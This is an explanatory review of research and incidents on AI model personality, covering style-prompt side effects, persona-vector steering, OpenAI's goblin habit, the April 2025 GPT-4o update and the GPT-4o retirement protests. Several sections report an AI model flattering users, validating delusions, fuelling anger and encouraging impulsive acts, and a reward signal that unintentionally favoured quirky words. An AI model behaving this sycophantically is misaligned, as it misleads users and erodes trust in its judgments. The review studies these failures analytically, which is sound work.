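In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how style instructions change a model's answers. They gave eight models the instruction "Please be friendly in your response", or the same sentence with one of twelve other styles, and compared the answers with answers to the same messages without the instruction. They asked for the same length in both cases. Another language model then judged which answer in each pair was more friendly, professional, helpful and so on. If an instruction had no effect on a quality, the judge would pick the styled answer about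 half the time.

Asking a model for one style regularly changed others. In everyday conversations, friendly answers from Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B beat neutral ones on professionalism in only 37.6 per cent of 500 comparisons. For a larger Google model, Gemma 4 31B, the figure was 16 per cent. Friendliness significantly reduced professionalism in six of the eight models. Across all pairs of different styles, the win rate differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points from 50 per cent, the rate expected if asking for one style had no effect on the other.

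Two settings can also affect each other differently. Asking the model to be helpful made its everyday answers more outgoing, but asking it to be outgoing made them less helpful.

Cho and colleagues looked at the wording of one model's friendly answers to see where the change came from. These answers used "wonderful", "great" and "lovely" more often, and added reassurance, offers of help and good wishes. This hints at a link to flattery, because a user who asks only for friendliness may also get more words of approval. But the researchers didn't measure praise, so it's unclear how many of those words were about the user. They also examined only the first reply in each conversation, and they used a model rather than a person as the judge.

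### Why a prompt alone is not enough

A prompt works only as well as the model has learned to follow it. A model trained only to predict text might treat "be candid" as the opening of an essay about candour. Later training fixes that, but it also gives the model a default manner, which can conflict with the prompt. This is one likely reason why, as the RLHF Book lecture puts it, prompting gets far but isn't stable. A short prompt also leaves out details. "Friendly", for example, doesn't specify how cheerful to be when the user's dog has just died. Developers can't write instructions for every such case, so they train the model on examples.

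OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company trained its models specifically to follow personality instructions. This is also reinforcement learning, but the model gets a personality prompt with each task, and the reward signal, an automatic score, measures how well the answer fits that personality. Developers may also save some answers for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples. After this training, the same short prompt should produce a stronger and steadier character.

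Cho and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They asked six models with public weights to be, for example, "friendly but professional", saved the answers, and then trained the models to prefer such answers when the prompt asked only for friendliness. Before the training, friendly answers from one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, beat neutral ones on professionalism 15 per cent of the time. Afterwards, with the same prompt, they did so 89 per cent of the time.

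Models also need training in how to use custom instructions, because they can apply them where they aren't relevant. A dog groomer who mentions her business in her instructions doesn't want dogs brought up whenever she asks about her tax return. OpenAI says it uses information from people's custom instructions to teach the model to adapt "without overdoing it", and users can opt out of this.

### The goblins

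Training a model for one personality can also change how it writes when that personality is switched off. OpenAI found this out through goblins.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI wasn't very worried. With GPT-5.4, a few months later, both staff and users noticed a much bigger increase.

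OpenAI found that the Nerdy preset produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The preset's system prompt explains some of this difference. It told the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language, but the passages OpenAI published don't mention any creatures.

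Training explained the rest. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words. This was unintended. The signal was supposed to favour playful writing, and goblin metaphors evidently counted as playful.

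Developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. The mentions could still be concentrated in Nerdy answers. For example, if goblins went from appearing in 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without it, both rates would triple. Even if Nerdy answers made up only 2.5 per cent of all responses, they would then account for about 72 per cent of the goblins.

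OpenAI thinks a feedback loop made the problem worse. Answers that mentioned goblins scored well, so the model produced more of them, and some were then used as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to mention goblins even more often. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The data also mentioned frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

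In mid-March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy preset, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause of the habit, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy preset. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid them, using a prompt to suppress a habit learned in training. The phrase "fuzzy chaos gremlin" in the help pages' Friendly sample, which is about teaching a raccoon tennis, may be another example of the habit.

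OpenAI's evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training is good but not conclusive. The two rates rose together, and the reward clearly favoured the words. But the company doesn't report the most direct test, which would have been to train a second model without the Nerdy reward and see whether goblins still appeared in its writing.

Mentions of goblins are harmless, but the same thing could happen with compliments. If the reward for a Friendly personality slightly favoured answers that praise the user, praise might become more common even for people who had never chosen Friendly. It would also be harder to notice, because a phrase like "great question" doesn't stand out the way a goblin does.

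Whereas OpenAI saw a trait spread beyond the setting where it was wanted, Anthropic has had trouble getting the traits it wants to appear in every setting. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

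Both accounts can be true, because a favourite word fits into almost any answer, while honesty about a bad business plan and honesty about a failed piece of code may call for quite different behaviour, so learning one need not bring the other. The goblins are also a single case, which came to light because the habit spread. A tic that stayed within the Nerdy preset would probably have passed as part of the character. Lindsey was summarising the team's view in a note about its priorities, not reporting a specific experiment. Neither account is enough to assume that the effects of training a personality will spread, or that they won't, so developers have to check each trait with the preset on and off.

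### Steering a trait inside the model

Developers can also change a trait without a prompt or further training, by altering the model's internal activity as it writes. The model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each of its many layers. Researchers have found that some personality traits correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers, called a persona vector.

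The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find one. Starting from nothing more than a description of the trait in words, an automated procedure gets the model to produce answers with the trait and answers without it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

v = average with the trait − average without the trait

To steer the model, a developer adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer as the model writes:

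new activations = old activations + α × v

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the trait. If the activations had only three numbers, warm answers might average (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and cool ones (0.3, 0.2, 0.7), which gives a difference of v = (0.6, 0, −0.2). At α = 2, the developer would add (1.2, 0, −0.4) every time. This seems ideal for a warmth slider because α can take any value, whereas ChatGPT's menu has three positions.

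The slider has a limited range, however. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of how steering affects short answers and their grading, used a strength of 2 at a layer near the middle of each model, because this is usually enough to change the behaviour measurably without making the text incoherent. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which tested many kinds of behaviour, steering matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which takes knowledge as well as manner. Coherence scored 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and the steered models often lost track of what the user had asked.

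Steering one trait can unintentionally change others. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites Bhandari and colleagues, who studied the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists commonly use to describe personality, which include extraversion and agreeableness. They found that the steering directions for these traits are not independent. In geometric terms, two directions are independent when they are at right angles. If they are at 60 degrees, each unit of movement along one also produces half a unit along the other, because the cosine of 60° is 0.5. If warmth and agreement were related like this in some model, turning up the warmth would also turn up the agreement. Whether traits move together may depend on the traits and the model, since Vennemeyer and colleagues changed agreement and praise separately in the experiments described earlier.

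Cho and colleagues compared steering with prompting and two kinds of training. They took cases where asking for one style had pushed another the wrong way, as when friendliness reduced professionalism, and tried to correct the second style without losing the first. For prompting, they asked for both styles, as in "Please be friendly but professional". For steering, they asked for friendliness and added a vector for professionalism. For training, they used saved answers from the prompted models, either as examples to imitate or as the better answer in a pair.

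| Method | Change in the style requested | Correction of the other style | Cases where the other style ended up on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | −13.5 points | +28.5 points | 87.5% |
| Steering | −21.9 points | +19.2 points | 50.0% |
| Training on examples | −22.1 points | +26.6 points | 83.3% |
| Training on pairs | −26.9 points | +29.8 points | 50.0% |

All four methods weakened the style that the prompt had asked for. Steering corrected the other style least, and prompting in plain language had the best balance overall. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the prompting figures include two models that the researchers couldn't steer or train, since they could access them only through a company's servers. Still, the results don't support the idea that changing a model's internals is more precise than prompting it. A user who wants both warmth and frankness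 probably does best to ask for both.

Persona vectors may be more useful for measuring a trait than for changing it. According to the Jungian paper, Frising and Balcells found in 2026 that Big Five directions were good at detecting traits but weaker at steering them. The same paper notes that Chen and colleagues had already extended persona vectors to sycophancy. A developer could use a sycophancy vector to check whether training for a friendlier preset had also made the model more sycophantic, including in answers written with the preset switched off. The check wouldn't require knowing which words to look for, as a search for goblins does.

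## What happened when companies changed the default personality?

OpenAI has repeatedly changed ChatGPT's default personality since April 2025, each time for everyone who hadn't chosen another one. Users complained first that ChatGPT flattered them and then that it was cold. More recently, they have complained that it used their names too often, and then that it didn't use them at all.

### The flattering update of April 2025

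In spring 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on 24 April and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. The entry in its *Model Release Notes* began with improvements to memory and to problem-solving in technical subjects.

Users shared examples of ChatGPT's new personality over the weekend. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which someone told ChatGPT that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." The blogger Tim Urban asked ChatGPT for feedback on chapters of a manuscript and joked that he now felt like Mark Twain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

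Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick remedy. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which said the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

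OpenAI thinks the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1.5 points above. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the flattering answer ends up half a point behind:

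0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1.5 = −0.5

If the two signals count equally, it ends up a quarter of a point ahead:

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1.5 = +0.25

Training would then favour flattery, although nobody had decided to reward it. OpenAI doesn't give the real weights and calls its explanation an early assessment. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

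Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people on the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy and had no test for it in its release process. It released the update based on the users' reactions, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

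The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, offered a guess about why people liked the model in a test and then objected to it within days. She thought a flattering answer probably wins when users compare two answers side by side, but that people hate it when every answer is flattering. She compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original in taste tests and then angered customers. The dog groomer might enjoy hearing once that her business plan is brilliant, but if ChatGPT then calls her shopping list brilliant too, she has reason to doubt the first compliment. Piper's explanation is only a guess, but it fits OpenAI's admission that it hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

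OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, and to announce even subtle changes. It also said a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users and that it would let them choose between several personalities. It released the first presets that August.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in users and removed GPT-4o for most of them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Within hours, users were posting protests, many under #keep4o. They described GPT-5 as less creative and less attentive to their feelings. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", a remark quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*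 (Lai, 2026). Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users but kept GPT-5 as the default.

OpenAI (2026) later said it made this decision because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to switch to another model for tasks such as coming up with creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

OpenAI may have deliberately removed some of what users missed. Wu notes that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The users who wanted GPT-4o back may not have been the people who mocked it for flattery in April. They were also asking for a different version, since OpenAI had already withdrawn the April one.

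Subscribers who chose GPT-4o didn't always get it. In September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for comfort could therefore lose it when they most wanted it. From 3 October, OpenAI sent many of these conversations to a version of GPT-5 Instant that it had trained to recognise distress.

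OpenAI made its default personality warmer again, first by adjusting GPT-5 in August and then by releasing GPT-5.1 in November. The company says that feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and its successor, GPT-5.2. Some users found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar, three months after others had complained that GPT-5 was cold.

Earlier model changes had mostly drawn different complaints. When OpenAI moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, users complained about accuracy and cost (Naito, 2025, *The GPT-4o Shock*). The reaction to GPT-5 was more like the one in 2023, when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Lai cites a study in which Replika users treated that change as the death of their companion. ChatGPT, however, is a general-purpose assistant, and many of its users had never set out to find a companion.

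### The retirement of GPT-4o and the 0.1 per cent

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and did so. By Wu's count, GPT-4o had been available for 641 days, 451 of them as the default. OpenAI said that newer models and settings now offered what people had missed, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The figure is good evidence that GPT-4o made up a tiny part of ChatGPT's daily use, but much weaker evidence of how many people wanted the model, mainly because free users couldn't choose it. OpenAI also doesn't say whether "users" means everyone with an account, everyone active that day or only those with access to the model.

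If the 0.1 per cent who chose GPT-4o each day is a share of the more than 800 million users OpenAI counted in November 2025, it amounts to about 800,000 people a day. Only paying subscribers could choose the model. If one user in twenty subscribed (an invented share), those 800,000 would be 2 per cent of subscribers. A daily count also misses people who used GPT-4o on other days. If each of its users chose it two days a week, about 2.8 million people would have used it in a week, or 7 per cent of subscribers.

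Even 7 per cent is a small minority, so OpenAI was right that the vast majority of use had moved elsewhere. But people often stay with a default because changing it takes effort, so the move doesn't show that they preferred GPT-5.2. Some who cared most about GPT-4o may also have cancelled their subscriptions before January, and others may have given up on it after the system kept switching them to another model. The figure also doesn't measure how much the remaining users would mind losing GPT-4o.

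### Tone changes in 2026

OpenAI kept adjusting the default personality during 2026. The first five changes below come from its model release notes, which describe them in a few sentences and give no measurements.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change in tone or style |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with a tone that adapts better to the context |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded, with the most important information first |
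| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation, with fewer overlong or bullet-heavy answers |
| December | GPT-6.2 | Natural use of people's names again |

OpenAI made the January change by editing the system prompt. Less than three weeks later, it made the same model more measured. An answer can be both chatty and level-headed, but a user who noticed both changes might reasonably have wondered how OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to sound.

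The 16 March change addressed a habit of ending answers with teasers, such as "I can tell you these three things that…". OpenAI presents this as a matter of tone. Teasers also give people a reason to send another message, so the change may have affected how long conversations lasted, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

In September some users complained that ChatGPT was starting nearly every reply with their name. OpenAI moved ordinary chats to GPT-6 in October and released GPT-6.2 in late November. Users then complained that ChatGPT used their names too rarely. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that one person went through six conversations without seeing their name, although ChatGPT knew it. In another case the chatbot used generic pet names even though it remembered the user's preferred nickname. Justin Bleuel of OpenAI explained in December that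 the company had asked the previous model to use names less often and had "overcorrected". GPT-6.2 may have followed that instruction more strictly than the previous model did.

### What did the protesters miss?

People who protested about GPT-4o may have lost something they were attached to, a tool they worked with, the freedom to choose, or all three. For example, a novelist who wrote with GPT-4o every evening might miss its company, find that her prompts no longer work, and resent not having a choice. Researchers have tried to separate these losses in three studies of public posts.

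Lai collected 1,482 English posts from X that contained the hashtag #keep4o and dated from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten codes applied. Their average agreement score was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. They found relational attachment, which covered friendship, emotional support and grief, in 402 posts (27 per cent), and dependence on GPT-4o as a tool in 192 (13 per cent). Both codes applied to 93 posts. More than half of all posts received none of the ten codes.

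The posts about attachment often treat GPT-4o as an individual that no other model could replace. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A typical complaint about losing a tool came from someone who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Others objected mainly to the lack of choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

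Lai also used word lists to test whether complaints about choice went with demands for rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 per cent used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. The posts about choice weren't significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Most of the difference in rights language came from 31 posts that contained words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which also used the language of rights. Lai concludes that the removal of choice was a key catalyst that turned private grievances into a collective protest. The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion, because people who write about politics or consumer rights may use both sets of words. Lai does describe the statistical results as associations and calls the pattern in the 31 posts suggestive.

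Wu's August 2026 study is much larger, covering 61,846 original posts in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts. The posts date from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, a period that includes the retirement, when posting peaked. Wu used the language model GPT-4o mini to sort the posts into categories. About 23,000 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards up to two categories. The most common reason was trust and the continuity of a relationship (37 per cent of these posts), followed by the model's style and the quality of its answers (31 per cent), users' rights (29 per cent) and the lack of an equivalent replacement (28 per cent). Only 11 per cent mentioned practical support and a shared working history, and most of those also mentioned trust or the relationship.

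In 46 per cent of the posts that contained demands, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 per cent they asked for access to GPT-4o.

Wu's percentages are less certain than the sample size suggests. So far, one person has recoded 200 posts to check the reasons, and their agreement with the majority label from five language models ranged from a kappa of 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main categories. Wu hasn't yet completed the same checks for the demands.

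Naito compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, over 90 per cent of them from X, and assigned each to a single category. Attachment was the main content of 78 per cent of the Japanese posts but 38 per cent of the English ones, which contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito also used a language model to code the posts. Its labels matched Naito's for 123 of the 150, and Naito alone settled the disagreements.

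Naito attributes the gap to culture, on the theory that people in Japan tend to see themselves more in terms of their relationships. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance in a sample of 150 posts, but it could have other causes. For example, the Japanese posts may have come from a close community of GPT-4o enthusiasts and the English ones from a wider public. The coders also disagreed most often about sarcasm and memes in English and about ambiguous emotion in Japanese, so some of the gap may come from the coding.

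| Study | Coded by | Attachment | Loss of a working tool | Loss of choice or rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | Two researchers; word lists for choice | 27% of posts | 13% | 5% mention it explicitly |
| Wu | A language model | 37% of posts that gave a reason | 11% | 29% |
| Naito, Japanese | One researcher and a language model | 78% of posts | 4% | 1% |
| Naito, English | One researcher and a language model | 38% of posts | 7% | 8% |

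The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the categories differ and Wu leaves out posts that gave no reason. For Naito, the last two columns show posts about habits or effects on daily life and posts that criticised how the company runs its service. Still, attachment is the most common reason in every row, well ahead of loss of a tool. Rights are far more prominent in Wu's study than in the other two. The protest may have become more political as it went on, or Wu's broader category may have included more posts.

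### Protesters and other users

None of these percentages applies to ChatGPT's users in general. The hashtag #keep4o is a demand, so someone who preferred GPT-5, or hadn't noticed the change, had little reason to use it. Naito searched for the model's name instead, but that still selected people who cared enough to post.

The number of people involved was also small. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts. Wu's came from 6,270, which would be about eight in every million users if the total were 800 million. Wu's accounts averaged nearly ten posts each, so a few very active people could strongly affect the totals. Those posts received 1.9 million likes, which suggests that more people sympathised, although one person can like hundreds of posts. Lai also points out that people may exaggerate their grief or anger in public.

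Users who didn't post may also have been unhappy with the change. Someone who missed GPT-4o as a confidant, for example, may not have wanted to say so under their own name. The studies are good evidence that some people felt a real loss, and they show how those people described it. To find out how common that feeling was, researchers would need to survey a random sample of users, including those who never post.

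The same caution applies to the mockery of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, because it came from users who chose to post. OpenAI's A/B test had a better sample for judging first impressions, but it did not detect the annoyance that built up over a few days.

### Were the newer models less empathetic?

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and self-harm. Each model went through each conversation five times, writing ten replies each time, for a total of 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including the three below.

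| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, and GPT-4o had the lowest average. The differences in the other two rows were significant. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting when someone was in danger, but more likely to give advice that, according to the judge, should come from a professional.

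The gaps between the models were larger in some conversations than on average. In one, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But when the user was having panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remember a model's best moments, and that GPT-4o had more of them because it was less consistent. Their figures give this little support. GPT-4o was much more erratic than GPT-5-mini at recognising crises, but only slightly more variable in empathy, and o4-mini varied more than either without attracting a similar following. Keeman and Keeman reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini. That may be true, but the researchers didn't ask users what they remembered.

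The test also may not have been able to detect what the protesters noticed. Half of the conversations with each model scored 9 or more for empathy, which left little room for one model to stand out. The judge was a product of the first author's company, and the researchers hadn't yet compared its scores with those of human experts. OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o in ChatGPT after November 2024, the date of the last fixed version it offers to developers, so the model in the test may have differed somewhat from the one people missed. The test also used GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o.

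The biggest problem is the prompt. Keeman and Keeman used the models directly, without ChatGPT's own instructions, and told all three to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". Asking for warmth could remove the difference that users had complained about. The results are evidence that a newer model can sound as empathetic as GPT-4o when asked to, but they don't rule out that ChatGPT had become colder by default.

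## How do people adjust their assistant, and does having control matter?

Users who disliked a new default had options besides protesting. The dog groomer could ask for a blunter answer in the chat, choose another preset, write standing instructions, build her own character, or take her business plan to another company's assistant.

### How many people change anything?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't appear to have published how many users change a personality setting, or what they change it to. OpenAI's *How people use ChatGPT*, which draws on messages from September 2026, covers what people talk about and the kinds of requests they make. The closest public figure for a preset is Nerdy's 2.5 per cent share of responses, which is not the share of people who used it.

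Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) screened 1,071 volunteers for *I wanted it to feel more personal*, a survey of people who had customised an assistant. All were supposed to have used social AI, meaning assistants and companions that simulate a social presence, but only 213 (20 per cent) said they had personalised one in a lasting way. This is only a rough guide to how common customisation is. The share among ordinary users could be lower, because people who take paid online surveys are probably more at ease with software than most, and 16 of the 213 seemed to have misunderstood what customisation meant. It could also be higher, because the question gave custom instructions and home-made characters as examples, so someone who had only picked Friendly from a menu might have answered no.

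Asking for a different tone in the chat doesn't change any setting, so it wouldn't show up in data on settings. *Generative Confidants* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI for emotional support, describes participants gradually learning to shape its replies. Twenty-one were aware of their control over the conversation, and many thought this control made the user mainly responsible if things went wrong. Skjuve and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar result, in which people who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and forgave its mistakes more readily. Control may therefore make people more lenient towards an assistant that serves them badly.

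Switching between products is also hard to measure. In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44 per cent of US adults said they used ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini, 17 per cent Copilot and 3 per cent the companion app Character.ai. The figures for all seven chatbots add up to 116 per cent, so some people must use more than one, but their reasons may be unrelated to personality.

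### What do people ask for?

After removing unsuitable answers, Skjuve and colleagues were left with 169 people who had customised an assistant, 63 per cent of whom had customised an OpenAI product. Most wanted a more useful assistant (83 per cent), for example one that wrote more clearly or needed less repeated prompting. Emotional support or companionship came second (40 per cent), followed by reliability (24 per cent) and more pushback (19 per cent). Fourteen per cent wanted to adjust how human the assistant seemed, and some of them wanted it less human. One preferred it "colder, so I feel a bit more in control".

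About 70 per cent of people later changed the first version of their instructions. The AI was involved in 41 per cent of cases, often because the user asked it to improve a draft. This is convenient, but a sycophantic model may be bad at evaluating instructions meant to make it less sycophantic.

### Eight sliders and three tasks

Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 60 people adjusted a chatbot while they talked to it, in *From Fixed to Flexible*. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had eight sliders, each from 1 to 5. Four controlled politeness, helpfulness, depth and energy, which the researchers call decency, serviceability, profoundness and vibrancy. The others controlled engagement, instability, neuroticism and subservience. Moving a slider changed the system prompt, which described every level. At the lowest level of politeness the chatbot might insult the user,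 and at the highest level of subservience it always agreed.

Each participant discussed three invented situations in random order. They set all eight sliders before each six-turn conversation and could move one slider after each turn. The researchers grouped people whose final settings were similar, and separately grouped them by how they had moved the sliders.

| Situation | Traits set high in the largest final groups | Most common way of adjusting |
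|---|---|---|
| Stress before a deadline | Helpfulness, politeness, engagement, energy and depth (47% of people); helpfulness only (38%) | Kept experimenting (63%) |
| A nightmare about a giant talking sandwich | Helpfulness, depth, engagement and politeness (58%) | Moved traits up and down in reaction to the replies (63%) |
| Leading a difficult team | Helpfulness and politeness (58%) | Chose settings early and kept them (48%) |

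People wanted different assistants for different tasks. They wanted depth in the nightmare task but not in the team problem task. In the deadline task, some wanted a lively partner and others a plain helper. The evidence on how they adjusted the assistant is less clear because, according to the paper's discussion, most people in the deadline task settled early, which contradicts the 63 per cent figure in its results.

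The subservience slider is the closest equivalent to a control over agreement, which ChatGPT's menu lacks. Its average fell below 3.5, the researchers' threshold for a dominant trait, in all four groups in the table, while politeness reached the threshold in three. With separate sliders for the two traits, these participants asked for politeness without turning subservience up to match. The name may have put them off, though, and more people might turn up a slider that did the same thing but was labelled "supportive".

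Average trust on a five-point scale rose from 3.57 before the study to 3.85 afterwards. The gain of 0.28 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40) is about half a standard deviation. But the study had no comparison group with a fixed personality, so it can't show that control caused the increase.

The first questionnaire also asked about AI systems in general, while the second asked about this chatbot. People may trust a chatbot that has just helped them more than they trust AI in general. That alone could produce the gain, even if nobody had moved a slider. Of the 60 participants, 15 said that moving the sliders had little effect.

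A better test would give a second group the same chatbot without sliders, set to whatever members of the first group had chosen. Both groups would answer the same questions about it.

### Does choosing matter in itself?

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, came closer to isolating the effect of choice, although they tested a chatbot's appearance and not its personality. They randomly assigned 162 US adults to chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that had no avatar, one picked from a gallery, or one the participant had created by describing it. People who had created an avatar reported more rapport. The type of avatar explained about 4 per cent of the variation in rapport, a fairly small effect.

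Even that result is uncertain. Brandt and Wang measured six main outcomes, and the p-value for rapport was 0.013. If avatars had no effect and the six outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 7.5 per cent. A home-made avatar may also suit its maker better than one from a gallery, in which case the benefit comes from the picture rather than from making it.

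The same experiment tested adaptation that users hadn't asked for. For half of the participants, the chatbot adjusted its style every turn to match theirs. These participants were less satisfied than those whose chatbot kept a steady style (d = 0.35), and they rated their chatbot as less adaptive (d = 0.48). Brandt and Wang suggest that the shifting style made the chatbot seem incoherent.

The IKEA effect is people's tendency to value what they have helped to make. *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (2023) describes a study in which people rated a robot more highly after setting it up themselves, partly because they felt ownership and accomplishment, although the effort involved had a negative effect on their ratings. The same paper reports that Wald, Heijselaar and Bosse (2021), in *Make your own*, found no direct effect of customising a chatbot on trust, but that how human the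 chatbot seemed was an important link between customisation and trust.

None of these experiments gave two groups the same personality and let only one group choose it, so they can't show whether people respond better to Candid because they picked it or because they like candour.

### Does it help if the personality matches the user's?

If people got on best with an assistant like themselves, a company could match them automatically. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) tested whether they do with 1,000 people in the UK. Each person spent three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as space exploration or taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant to be extroverted or introverted, and to argue for or against a proposal on the topic.

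Matching the assistant's personality to the user's didn't increase trust. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted assistant equally, but introverts trusted the introverted one less than extroverts did (r = 0.19, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one). Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may find it harder to keep a conversation going when the assistant doesn't take the lead.

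Shared opinions mattered more for trust than shared personality. When the researchers analysed both kinds of match together, trust rose by 0.22 standard deviations for each standard deviation of closer opinion, and fell by 0.07 for each standard deviation of closer personality. An assistant that learns to please its user may therefore gain more trust by adopting the user's views than their personality.

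*Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025) seems to contradict this. In the study, 150 people planned a trip with an assistant that expressed all of the Big Five traits at a low, medium or high level, with 50 people per level. People rated the medium version higher than the low one on all six measures, including trust and enjoyment, and higher than the high one on intelligence and likeability. People whose own traits were closer to the assistant's also rated it more highly.

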